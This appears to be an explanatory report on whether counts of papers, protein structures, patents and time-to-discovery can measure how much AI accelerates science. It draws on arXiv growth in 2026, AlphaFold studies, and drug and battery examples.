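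The totals could have shown no clear rise even if individual adopters were posting 36% more papers. If one author in ten had adopted AI by mid-2024, a 36% increase for each adopter would have raised the total by only 3.6%. A rise that small, spread over a year and a half, would be hard to see in monthly figures that typically differ from the trend by about 5%.

The totals changed more clearly between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. In September 2026, arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions. The table shows how much the number of papers in selected fields grew between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. It also shows how far each field was above its earlier trend from December 2025 to September 2026.

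| Field on arXiv | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Above earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% | 26.5% |
| Statistics | 15.1% | 38.3% | 26.1% |
| Economics and finance | 22.5% | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| Quantum physics | 13.3% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| Particle physics, theory | 4.3% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Particle physics, experiment | 13.8% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% | 8.8% |
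| Computer science | 23.9% | 33.0% | 5.5% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% | −12.0% |

Theoretical fields mostly grew more than experimental ones. Particle physics allows a useful comparison between theory and experiment because its theorists and experimenters share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Growth in theory papers jumped in 2026, while growth in experimental papers slowed. The last column shows no such difference, but the trend for experimental papers is too flat and noisy for the figure to mean much.

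One explanation is that AI can't make a particle accelerator or a telescope produce data any faster. Another is that plausible papers are easiest to produce in theoretical work, which doesn't require collecting data. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether a field is advancing faster or filling up with papers nobody needed. In mathematics there is at least independent evidence that AI can produce correct new results.

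Use of AI tools does not explain the order of the fields very well. In the one survey available to Contaldi, economists and social scientists were the most likely to use a popular coding agent in February 2026, and mathematicians were the least likely. Yet the number of mathematics papers more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of that increase came from growth in the number of authors, rather than from a few people posting many papers. The number of single-author papers rose within a year by 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics, and by 44% in quantitative biology, even though the total number of papers in that field fell. Some researchers may now be using AI for work that once required a colleague.

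### When writing gets cheaper

Before AI, writing a paper took weeks, so researchers tended to write up only the results that seemed worth the effort. A paper count was therefore a rough count of those results. As writing takes less time, less important results become worth writing up.

Suppose a researcher has five results this year, worth 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1 in some common unit, and writing a paper takes effort equivalent to 4. She writes up the first three, worth 23 in total. If AI reduces the effort to 1.5, she also writes up the fourth. Her paper count rises by a third, but the value of her published results rises by only 9%. She also saves time on the first three papers, but this raises her count only if she spends that time on further papers. The count may also jump for a year or two while people write up old results, then fall back once the backlog is gone.

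Data on submissions fit this account fairly well. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a study of the management journal *Organization Science*, which received 42% more submissions after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the increase was in manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without sending to reviewers. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences. Scores rose over the years and were typically higher for papers the conferences did not accept. At ICLR, reviewers' average rating of accepted papers fell only from 6.59 in 2023 to 6.43 in 2025, so selection still seems to keep out most of the weaker work.

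Editors' impressions vary. On a panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one editor had seen more incoherent papers but couldn't say whether AI was responsible. Another said careful authors now use AI to improve their presentation, which makes their papers harder to reject at first glance, so more of them reach associate editors.

Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence that good prose has become a less reliable sign of good research. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and the quality of the research by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable AI text, but a lower chance among papers with it. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR. Publication is a crude measure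 of quality, especially for preprints that had been online for only a few months, but the reviewers' scores don't have that problem.

Editors and reviewers used to learn something about a manuscript from its writing with little effort. If they now have to study the methods of every polished manuscript, the extra time they spend offsets some of the time that AI saves authors.

Archives and journals have started to ration submissions. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two new papers a month from each submitter. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota after its submissions had tripled in a year, and *California Management Review* now charges a fee. These rules also change what a count measures. Lawford considers an author who may submit only K of M manuscripts, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who always picks the best. The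 average value of the submitted papers is then

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

With a limit of two submissions, an author who has four manuscripts submits papers worth 0.70 on average. If AI helps the author write ten instead, the average rises to 0.86, but the paper count stays at two.

The calculation assumes that the extra manuscripts are as good as the old ones and that authors can tell which of their papers are best. The second assumption has some support, even though authors can overrate their papers' chances. In a survey at a computer science conference, they typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the actual rate was about 25%. But at another conference, the order in which authors ranked their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Whatever effect the quotas have on quality, researchers can't simply treat arXiv's records from before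 and after September 2026 as a single series.

### More papers, more progress?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could increase the number of papers while leaving progress unchanged or even slowing it. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or declined. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

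Several measures suggest that research is becoming less productive, though none is very good by itself. One index counts a paper as "disruptive" if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. The share of disruptive papers has fallen over time. In a survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from recent decades about as important as earlier ones, although far more people now do research. Economists have also found that it takes more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

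Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several ways in which faster production could slow progress. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows they may rely on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas. Universities reward people for publishing often, which discourages slow and risky projects. Mistakes also spread to later work that builds on flawed papers, which can waste years. The two researchers collected errors in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Finally, AI can delay the search for a better theory by making good predictions from a wrong one, as astronomers once did by adding circles to an Earth-centred model of the planets. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators, therefore advises against further incentives for scientists to adopt AI.

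Some direct evidence supports the point about attention. Lawford cites a study of economics working papers, which found that when more came out in the same week, each got less media coverage and later did worse in publication and citations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and also concluded that the system is now limited by trustworthy evaluation, not by the production of papers.

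The long-run figures don't show that extra papers are useless. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, science may have needed all that growth just to keep progress steady. In that case, more production, with or without AI, would help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that easy discoveries are running out, because new tools keep opening up new fields. But they accept that the evidence for a slowdown is much clearer when progress is measured relative to the money and people involved than in absolute terms.

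The measures of progress are also open to challenge. Critics of the disruption index say it may simply reflect changing citation habits, and it doesn't count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. Nobel Prizes often come decades after the discovery, so they can't yet measure the effects of language models.

Some evidence on how scientists use AI also points away from crowding. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited slightly more recent and less famous work than before, and more books. Hao and colleagues found narrowing when AI was used as a research method, so their result may not apply to people who use chatbots to search the literature. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a blog essay on their study, makes the same distinction but argues that chatbots are likely to make the problem worse, because researchers already copy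 formats that reviewers tend to accept, such as the survey experiment in political science, and language models are very good at reproducing formats.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders they criticize were talking about much more capable future systems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an AI that writes better papers doesn't by itself give anyone more time to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument becomes much weaker only if AI also makes results easier to check and understand. They consider this possible and mention projects that use AI to find errors in published papers.

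Paper counts can't show how much AI accelerates research, because they include incorrect results as well as correct ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews early studies of generative AI and research output, including the study of 41 million papers, and notes that none of them measures whether the results are correct. A more informative study would take random samples of papers from before and after the surge of 2026, have specialists check them without knowing the dates, and count only the results that pass the check and that other researchers later use.

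## AlphaFold and the output of structural biology

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, has a better count of its output than most fields. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit new protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in order to publish them. The archive also records measures of each structure's quality. The count still needs some cleaning, because teams occasionally deposit hundreds of near-identical structures on the same day. AlphaFold, a powerful AI tool, became available to the field on a known date, so economists can study its effect without first working out who used it.

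### What it takes to solve a structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. A protein structure is a map of that shape. Biologists can cheaply infer the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive.

The most common method for determining a protein's structure is X-ray crystallography. Researchers purify the protein, grow it into crystals, fire X-rays at them and work out the protein's shape from how the rays scatter. A single structure can take months or years, and *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $100,000 to $300,000. Many attempts fail. In a large US program that ran from 2000 to 2017, fewer than 3% of the proteins researchers selected led to deposited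 structures. Since the 1970s, researchers have solved about 130,000 different structures, which cover less than 0.1% of known proteins.

Biologists have therefore long tried to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994, they have tested their methods in a contest that uses solved but unpublished structures. The judges treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experiment. Until 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021, the company released the program and about 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. ("AlphaFold" means the second version from here on.)

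The release works as a *natural experiment*, an event that changes conditions for some cases and not for others without a researcher arranging it. Few people had expected such accurate predictions so soon, so scientists had little chance to plan around them. The predictions were also mostly redundant for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but gave biologists their first view of the likely shape of proteins that had none.

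### Experiments continued at the same rate

If predictions count as output, the release multiplied the number of available structures by more than 1,500. But the output of experimental structures hardly changed. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) counted 61,638 experimental structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. The quarterly number was about the same before and after July 2021, as was the number of papers reporting such structures, even in the most prestigious journals. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects.

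This is only a before-and-after comparison, and a flat count could hide two opposite effects, if predictions made some experiments quicker and others unnecessary.

There is good evidence that AlphaFold's predictions made part of the work easier. X-ray measurements don't contain all the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, so crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their amino acid sequence. Before AlphaFold, crystallographers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved structure than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was less than 10 points. Among the structures in this group that were solved with the shortcut and have a reported template, more than half started from an AlphaFold prediction.

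But 87% of the structures in Hill and Stein's data already had an experimental structure similar enough to use as a template, so only a minority needed a predicted one. A template also speeds up only the last stage of the work. Researchers still have to purify the protein and grow the crystals, and both steps remain bottlenecks.

*What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is critical of the AI industry, cites a survey from what seems to be a later version of Hill and Stein's paper. In the survey, laboratory researchers spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. If their other work took as many hours as before, they would spend about a quarter less time on structures and complete the whole job 1.13 times as fast. They could have spent the saved time on something other than more structures, which would fit the flat count of structures.

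In the same survey, only 6% of structural biologists said they always or usually trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation. They have reasons to be careful. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were noticeably out of position. Proteins also change shape when they bind to a drug or another molecule, while AlphaFold tends to predict one dominant shape and overlook experimental conditions, as ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) explains. Hill and Stein also suggest that some scientists may keep doing experiments because that is what they have trained to do.

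### Research on newly predicted proteins

Other biologists use structures without solving any themselves. To measure AlphaFold's effect on their work, Hill and Stein compared 502,791 proteins that had no experimental structure before July 2021 with 43,855 that did. The unsolved proteins are the treated group, because AlphaFold gave scientists new information about them, and the solved proteins are the control group.

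The data come from SwissProt, a database whose curators read papers and link each one to the proteins it covers. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures. One of the remaining papers shows how a prediction can lead to new research. Biologists studying fertilization in zebrafish had found a protein on the egg that sperm must recognize, but they didn't know how sperm recognized it. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that it is one of three sperm proteins that together recognize the egg protein, and they tested the idea in the laboratory.

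SwissProt links that paper to eight proteins. Hill and Stein therefore counted papers in three ways: once for each linked protein, divided equally among the linked proteins (here an eighth each), or only if the paper concerned a single protein.

From 2017 to 2020, solved proteins had an average of 4.83 linked papers each, and unsolved ones had 0.55. Groups this different can't be expected to gain the same number of papers, so the difference-in-differences compares their growth rates, as the study of preprints did for authors with and without AI. The groups' similar trends before 2021 support the assumption that their growth rates would have stayed equal without AlphaFold.

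Research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how papers were counted, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone. The estimate falls to 7% to 17% if solved proteins also include those that share 30% of their sequence with a protein whose structure was known. The shift appeared in five of the six largest categories of research, including work on what proteins do and how they contribute to disease.

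### A shift or an increase

A relative rise doesn't show that the total amount of research grew. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the yearly number of all linked papers fell in both groups after 2021, by 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. The relative rise of 16% comes from dividing the share that remained for unsolved proteins (0.71) by the share that remained for solved ones (0.61). Much of the fall probably reflects the time curators need to add recent papers. This delay wouldn't bias the comparison if it were the same for both groups, but it would if curators added papers on little-known proteins sooner.

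Even with complete data, the same result could appear if scientists switched subjects without publishing more papers. When Hill and Stein divide each paper among its proteins, about 56 of every 100 papers before 2021 were about solved proteins and 44 about unsolved ones. If scientists had switched five of those papers from solved to unsolved proteins, the split would be 51 to 49 and the total would still be 100. Research on unsolved proteins would have risen 11% and research on solved proteins would have fallen 9%, a relative rise of 22%, which is Hill and Stein's estimate for this way of counting. If scientists had instead added papers on unsolved proteins without giving up any others, the same estimate would mean about 10% more papers overall.

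Like the synthetic control for mathematics papers, the comparison also misses any effect that both groups share. A shift of effort toward unsolved proteins may still add value, because scientists had neglected many of them.

To check whether AlphaFold caused the shift, Hill and Stein looked at citations. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. This supports their explanation, but only about 2% of all papers cited AlphaFold. A relative rise of 35% would require at least one in seven papers on unsolved proteins to be one that would not otherwise have been written about them. Either many scientists used predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else contributed to the shift.

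The researchers found no similar rise in early drug research. They counted published tests of how strongly small molecules bind to each protein, because most drugs work by binding to a protein. The estimated relative rise was 2%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the average rise in basic research. The count also leaves out the many tests that drug companies keep private.

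If the effect really is small, one reason may be that a structure alone isn't enough, as Hill and Stein suggest. Before testing molecules, researchers also need to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, and finding out still takes laboratory work. Biologists hadn't already solved the structure of every protein that a drug could target. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

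### Researchers who adopted AlphaFold

The Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, studied what happened to the output of people who adopted AlphaFold. Its paper, *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), counts a researcher or laboratory as a user from the first time they cited work in the AlphaFold group. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept control of the methods and conclusions.

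The main comparison group was researchers doing other structural biology. The lab matched users with non-users who had similar publication records, fields and locations, and compared changes in their output. It also studied people who built on other recent advances, using 90 influential papers on AI methods, protein prediction without AI, and other structural biology methods. This second comparison is useful because if users of every new method gain equally, AlphaFold itself may not be the cause of its users' gains.

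AlphaFold users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the main comparison group, and the increase was larger than for users of the other advances on almost every measure. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the 45% to 49% figure covers new submissions in general. The lab separately measured how much the structures differed from known ones and found that users' structures were more unusual but often less finely detailed.

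The number of papers rose much less, by 2.5% for researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. The table shows mixed results for applied research. All figures are relative to other structural biology.

| Outcome | Papers building on AlphaFold | Researchers using it | Laboratories using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-related research | No significant rise | +9.3% | +5.0% |
| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No significant rise | No significant rise |
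| Citations in patents | +36.8% | +22.6% | +34.2% |

The gains in patent citations were similar for the other new methods, so working at the forefront of the field may explain them better than AlphaFold does. The gain in clinical citations for papers was about twice as large as for other prediction methods, but it is based on only 267 clinical articles that cited papers building directly on AlphaFold. It is also odd that papers gained clinical citations when the people and laboratories using AlphaFold did not. In their summary report, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that applied work may be too rare or too concentrated for an effect to show up reliably.

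### Users and the whole field

AlphaFold users submitted almost 50% more structures, while the field as a whole submitted no more than before. This may be partly because users are only part of the field, so the total rises by a smaller percentage than their own output, as with preprints.

About 16% of the papers in the lab's data had a direct or indirect link to AlphaFold. If AlphaFold users also accounted for 16% of structures and nobody else's output changed, a 47% rise in users' output would raise the total by 7.5%, which Hill and Stein could easily have missed in quarterly counts. If users accounted for half of all structures, the total would rise by about 24%, which would be hard to miss. Users' true share is uncertain. After the release, researchers named an AlphaFold prediction for only about 9% of structures with a reported template, but users' share could be higher because the lab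 counts all of a user's later structures, whether or not AlphaFold helped with them.

This explanation is sufficient for papers. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu compared all structural biologists, whether or not they used AlphaFold, with other life scientists and found no change in the number of papers structural biologists published. A 2.5% rise among users would be very hard to detect in such a comparison. Yu did find that structural biologists' new projects received 10% more citations.

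Selection effects probably also explain some of the gap for structures. Even after matching, laboratories that used AlphaFold had previously submitted more structures than those that didn't. The way the lab dates adoption could add to the problem, because a scientist who starts a project on a protein's structure is likely both to cite AlphaFold and to submit a structure, even if the prediction didn't speed up the work. The lab found no significant rise in users' output before adoption. This is evidence against a long-running difference in growth, but not against new projects leading to both the citations and the submissions.

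Mohnen and Gans provide a further test using a method that doesn't depend on who chose to use AlphaFold. They compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, they estimate that AlphaFold raised the number of submitted structures by 41%. Since an effect this large can appear without any selection of users, selection can't be assumed to explain the whole gap.

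But their estimate is also relative. Suppose four-fifths of structures are of well-predicted proteins. If their number rises by 6% and the number of other structures falls by 25%, well-predicted proteins have gained 41% relative to the rest, but the total is almost unchanged. Users could likewise gain at the expense of non-users, for example if laboratories compete for limited time at X-ray facilities.

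The difference between AlphaFold users and the field as a whole therefore explains the results for papers well, but only part of the gap for structures. Researchers could investigate the rest of that gap by checking whether people who never adopted AlphaFold submitted fewer structures after 2021. They could also group structural biologists by the proteins they studied before the release, since those working without good templates had the most to gain. This grouping wouldn't depend on who chose to adopt AlphaFold.

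### Which proteins scientists study

Scientists could run as many experiments as before but on different proteins. Hill and Stein checked whether scientists had shifted towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, where an experiment adds the most. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins that scientists solved fell by about one point, a small change given that scores typically vary by ten.

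They contrast this with Qian (2026), who compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists moved away from very well-predicted ones, especially where few other researchers needed the structure. Both results can be true. Suppose half the experiments are on a class with an average score of 92 and half are on a class with an average of 80, so the overall average is 86. If scientists then choose proteins that score one point lower within each class, but the first class grows to 58% of experiments, the overall average is still about 86.

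Mohnen and Gans found more experiments on well-predicted proteins. For fully covered proteins, follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%, but first structures did not rise. Many of the extra structures showed a protein in a different shape or bound to another molecule, which AlphaFold's standard predictions don't provide. This fits with Qian's result if a good prediction makes it less worthwhile to solve a protein's basic shape but easier to study how the protein works.

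Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led scientists to less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found fewer structures from new protein families and fewer with new kinds of fold. Sun, Choi and Yin studied 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in research on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past, while Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so a general move towards unfamiliar proteins would largely cancel out of Mohnen and Gans's estimate. Counting structures can't settle the question, because the twentieth structure of a familiar protein adds as much to the total as the first from an unknown family. The answer matters for future prediction models because they learn from the structures that scientists submit.

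## Patents and time to discovery

Few fields have an archive as well organized as the Protein Data Bank. Economists usually track applied research by counting patents, because patent offices keep long records and check each application for novelty. Other researchers measure how long a discovery took, or estimate how long it would have taken without AI. All of these methods can produce large figures that are poor measures of acceleration.

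### What a patent count measures

A patent is the legal right to stop others from making or using a new device, substance or process for a limited number of years. The inventor files an application that describes the invention, and an examiner at the patent office decides whether it is new and potentially useful. If the office grants the patent, later patents may cite it as related earlier work.

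| Event | What it shows | When outsiders can count it | What can change the count without more invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Someone thought protection was worth the cost | Usually about 18 months later | Cheaper applications |
| Grant | An examiner accepted the invention as new and useful | About 28 months after filing, on average, in the US | A faster or slower patent office |
| Citation | A later patent treated the invention as related | Over many years, as later patents appear | More patents to do the citing |

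Patent applications are typically published 18 months after filing, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2026). Squires (2026), the head of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), testified that the average time to a final decision was 27.9 months in February 2026. Applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for an examiner's first response, up from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 (USPTO, 2026).

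Examination delays affect the number of grants as well as their timing. The USPTO had almost 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025 and planned to cut the backlog from about 788,000 to 688,000 in the year to September 2026. If two-thirds of those 100,000 applications succeed, they will eventually add about 67,000 grants, a fifth of a normal year's total, with no increase in the number of inventions.

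*Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990), an influential survey, reports that the US granted two-thirds of patent applications in the 1970s. France granted over 90% and Germany only 35%, largely because the countries' patent offices had different procedures and resources.

Patents also differ enormously in value. Griliches describes research that inferred the value of European patents from whether their owners kept paying renewal fees, and found that between 5% and 10% of patents accounted for half the total value. Suppose a company has 100 patents, and ten of them are worth as much as the other 90 combined. If AI helps it obtain 19 more ordinary patents, its patent count rises by 19% but their total value rises by only about 11%. One more patent as valuable as the average of the top ten would raise the count by 1% and the total value by 5%.

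The number of patents can fall much more than their total value. Between 1965 and 1975, the number of patents per scientist fell sharply in France, Germany and the UK. After economists adjusted for the value of the patents, the total per scientist was stable in Germany and the UK and only slightly lower in France. This adjustment covers only what the patent right is worth to its owner, which can be much less than what the invention is worth to everyone else.

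Patent counts are an especially poor measure of short-term changes in research output, which a study of AI needs to detect. In the studies Griliches reviewed, differences in research spending typically explained about 90% of the variation in patent counts between companies, but only about 30% of the variation within a company over time. Jacob Schmookler, an early user of patent statistics, hoped they would explain US productivity growth, but he found hardly any correlation. He came to treat patents as a sign of how much inventing people were doing rather than how much they achieved.

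Three decades later, *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) still describes the limits of such statistics as a core issue.

### Why some fields patent more

Drug companies have a strong reason to patent because competitors could otherwise copy a molecule that took years to test. In a survey of US industries that Griliches cites, drug makers rated patents as more effective protection than any other industry did. Yet they obtained far fewer patents per dollar of research than paper companies, which rated patents slightly below average. One reason is that good protection encourages companies to spend more on research as well as to patent more, which raises both the numerator and the denominator of patents per dollar.

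Companies can patent some software, but a program may be out of date before an examiner first looks at the application. Many companies keep their methods secret instead. In IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026), Lily Iacurci of the patent data company IFI Claims says that some companies with AI inventions hold only a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets. *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) uses trademarks because patents miss much of the AI product development across the economy. However, a trademark protects a brand, so trademark counts reflect products more than research.

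Mathematicians can't patent a theorem, though they can sometimes patent a device or process that uses one. An economist who discovers why people save too little usually has nothing to patent either. Patent counts are low in these fields because patent law doesn't cover most of their discoveries, so we can't learn where AI helps more by comparing them with patent counts in drug research.

Even among fields that patent a lot, someone has to decide which field each patent belongs to. Griliches gives the example of a new plow that a chemical company invents, a machinery company makes and farmers use, which an economist could reasonably assign to any of the three industries. The choice can make patent counts misleading. US statistics once showed rapid growth in Japanese aircraft patents, although Japan had only a rudimentary aircraft industry, because the statisticians had counted every engine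 patent under both cars and aircraft. Almost all the Japanese engine patents were for cars.

### Patents about AI and patents made with AI

WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) counts 37,808 inventions in generative AI in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The count covers inventions about AI, whether or not AI helped make them. It leaves out inventions in other fields that AI did help make, such as a better glue that a chemist found using a chatbot.

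A single company can also noticeably affect patent totals. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* attributes 2,985 groups of related generative AI patents to the Japanese company SoftBank, which filed nearly all of them in 2023. They became public in 2025 and make up almost 8% of that year's generative AI inventions.

US patent applications fell by 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019, according to Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). If that figure covers published applications, as such counts usually do, most of them were filed in 2023 and 2024. Neither this overall fall nor the boom in AI patent applications measures how much AI helped inventors.

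A better approach is to find out which companies use AI and follow all their patents. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) did this for 2,600 listed US companies in *AI and Productivity*. They used software installation records to find the year each company first installed an AI product, such as the machine learning framework TensorFlow. The records showed that 518 companies had done so, the earliest in 2016. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare these companies with those that had not yet adopted AI or never did.

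Three years after adoption, adopters were filing 19.1% more patents than if their filings had followed the same trend as other companies'. The study counts only successful applications, by filing date, and stops in 2021 because many later applications were still awaiting a decision. It therefore doesn't cover the use of ChatGPT or coding agents. With a similar delay, a study of the tools of 2026 could not appear until about 2030.

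The effect may also not be entirely due to AI. A company with new, more ambitious managers might both adopt AI and file more patents. Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before adoption, which counts against a long-running advantage but not against a change of management that coincided with adoption. They also predicted which companies would adopt AI from their hiring links, as of 2010, to universities strong in AI, and again found a positive effect. This method isolates the effect of AI only if those links affected patenting through AI alone. These universities may also supply good inventors in other fields, although the researchers adjusted for links to the top ten universities.

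Even if AI caused the whole 19.1% increase in patents, not all of it would be a gain in speed, because adopters also raised their research spending and hired more inventors. For example, a company with 10% more inventors and 19.1% more patents produces about 8% more patents per inventor. The study found higher output per inventor, so extra staff probably don't explain the whole increase. Its 19.1% estimate is still much better evidence than the patent figure in the withdrawn MIT study.

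The adopters' patents received more citations as well. New patents have had less time to collect citations than old ones, so Acharya and colleagues calculated

adjusted citations = citations to a patent / average citations to patents filed in the same year and technology class

The average patent in every class and year therefore scores 1. If AI made all chemical patents twice as useful, their average score would still be 1. The measure can show that adopters gained on their competitors, but not that a field improved or that chemistry gained more than electronics. Gains in citations also aren't specific to AI. AlphaFold's users received more patent citations, but so did users of other new methods.

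### Who counts as the inventor

Patent records don't show how much AI contributed, because US law allows only people to be inventors. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) replaced rules from early 2024. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. To qualify as an inventor, a person who used AI must have conceived the invention, which means having a "specific, settled idea" of the solution and not just a goal or a research plan. Examiners normally presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

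This could make patents a worse measure as AI improves. If a chemist has the idea for a molecule and AI helps refine it, the chemist can patent it. If the chemist only asks for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and AI provides one, nobody may qualify as its inventor. Patent records would omit the inventions to which AI contributed most if applicants follow the rule, and would include them without showing AI's contribution if applicants stretch it.

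It is not obvious when a person who used AI counts as an inventor. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) describes a survey about six cases of AI-assisted invention. Respondents generally thought that prompting a generative model was not enough. They were more willing to accept as an inventor someone who had chosen the inputs for an AI simulation to improve an existing technology.

AI is also making patents easier to write. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former Google and Meta lawyers said experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted applications in blind tests. As with papers, easier writing could lead to more filings for minor inventions.

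### Where the clock starts and stops

The time to a discovery depends on which start and end points are chosen, though it seems a more direct measure than a count of patents. Acharya and colleagues describe a Microsoft project to find a new electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a battery. AI models cut 32.6 million hypothetical materials to about 500,000, and further screening left 18 for the laboratory. Researchers then made and tested the best one. The project took less than nine months, while such work is said to normally take years.

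The measured period starts after Microsoft had built the AI models and ends long before a battery goes on sale. The comparison time of "years" is also an estimate, since nobody ran the same search without AI. The project may well have been much faster than usual, but a battery maker who has to test the electrolyte for safety and durability would see a smaller speedup.

Drugs show the difference more clearly, because regulators require companies to test them in stages. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety, Phase 2 trials look for early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test whether the benefit holds up in more patients. Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has gone further than most drugs found with AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. The company's software identified the protein TNIK as a target, and other software designed a molecule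 to block it. *AI Meets IPF* describes the drug as the first with both a target and a design discovered by AI to show promising results in a Phase 2a trial.

In that trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The Phase 3 trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, a period that designing the molecule faster does not shorten.

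Even the start of Phase 3 has two possible dates. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on July 7 that it had begun the trial, but it gave the first patient a dose on September 9. The end is harder to choose:

- If discovery means finding a molecule worth testing, the clock stopped before the first trial.
- If it means early evidence of benefit, the clock stopped with the Phase 2a results.
- If it means a drug that doctors can prescribe, the clock is still running. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well.

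Trials also take much longer than the treatment itself. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported the first Phase 2 dose in 2023. More than three years passed before the first Phase 3 dose, although the Phase 2 treatment lasted only 12 weeks for each patient. The rest of the time went on work such as finding patients, analysing the results and preparing the next trial. AI might speed up some of this work, but a fast design program won't do so by itself.

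Suppose a drug normally takes four years to design and eight to test and approve. If AI cuts the design stage to a year and a half, that stage is 2.7 times as fast, but the whole process takes 9.5 years instead of 12 and is only 1.26 times as fast. A company that measures only the time up to the start of the first trial would report the larger figure.

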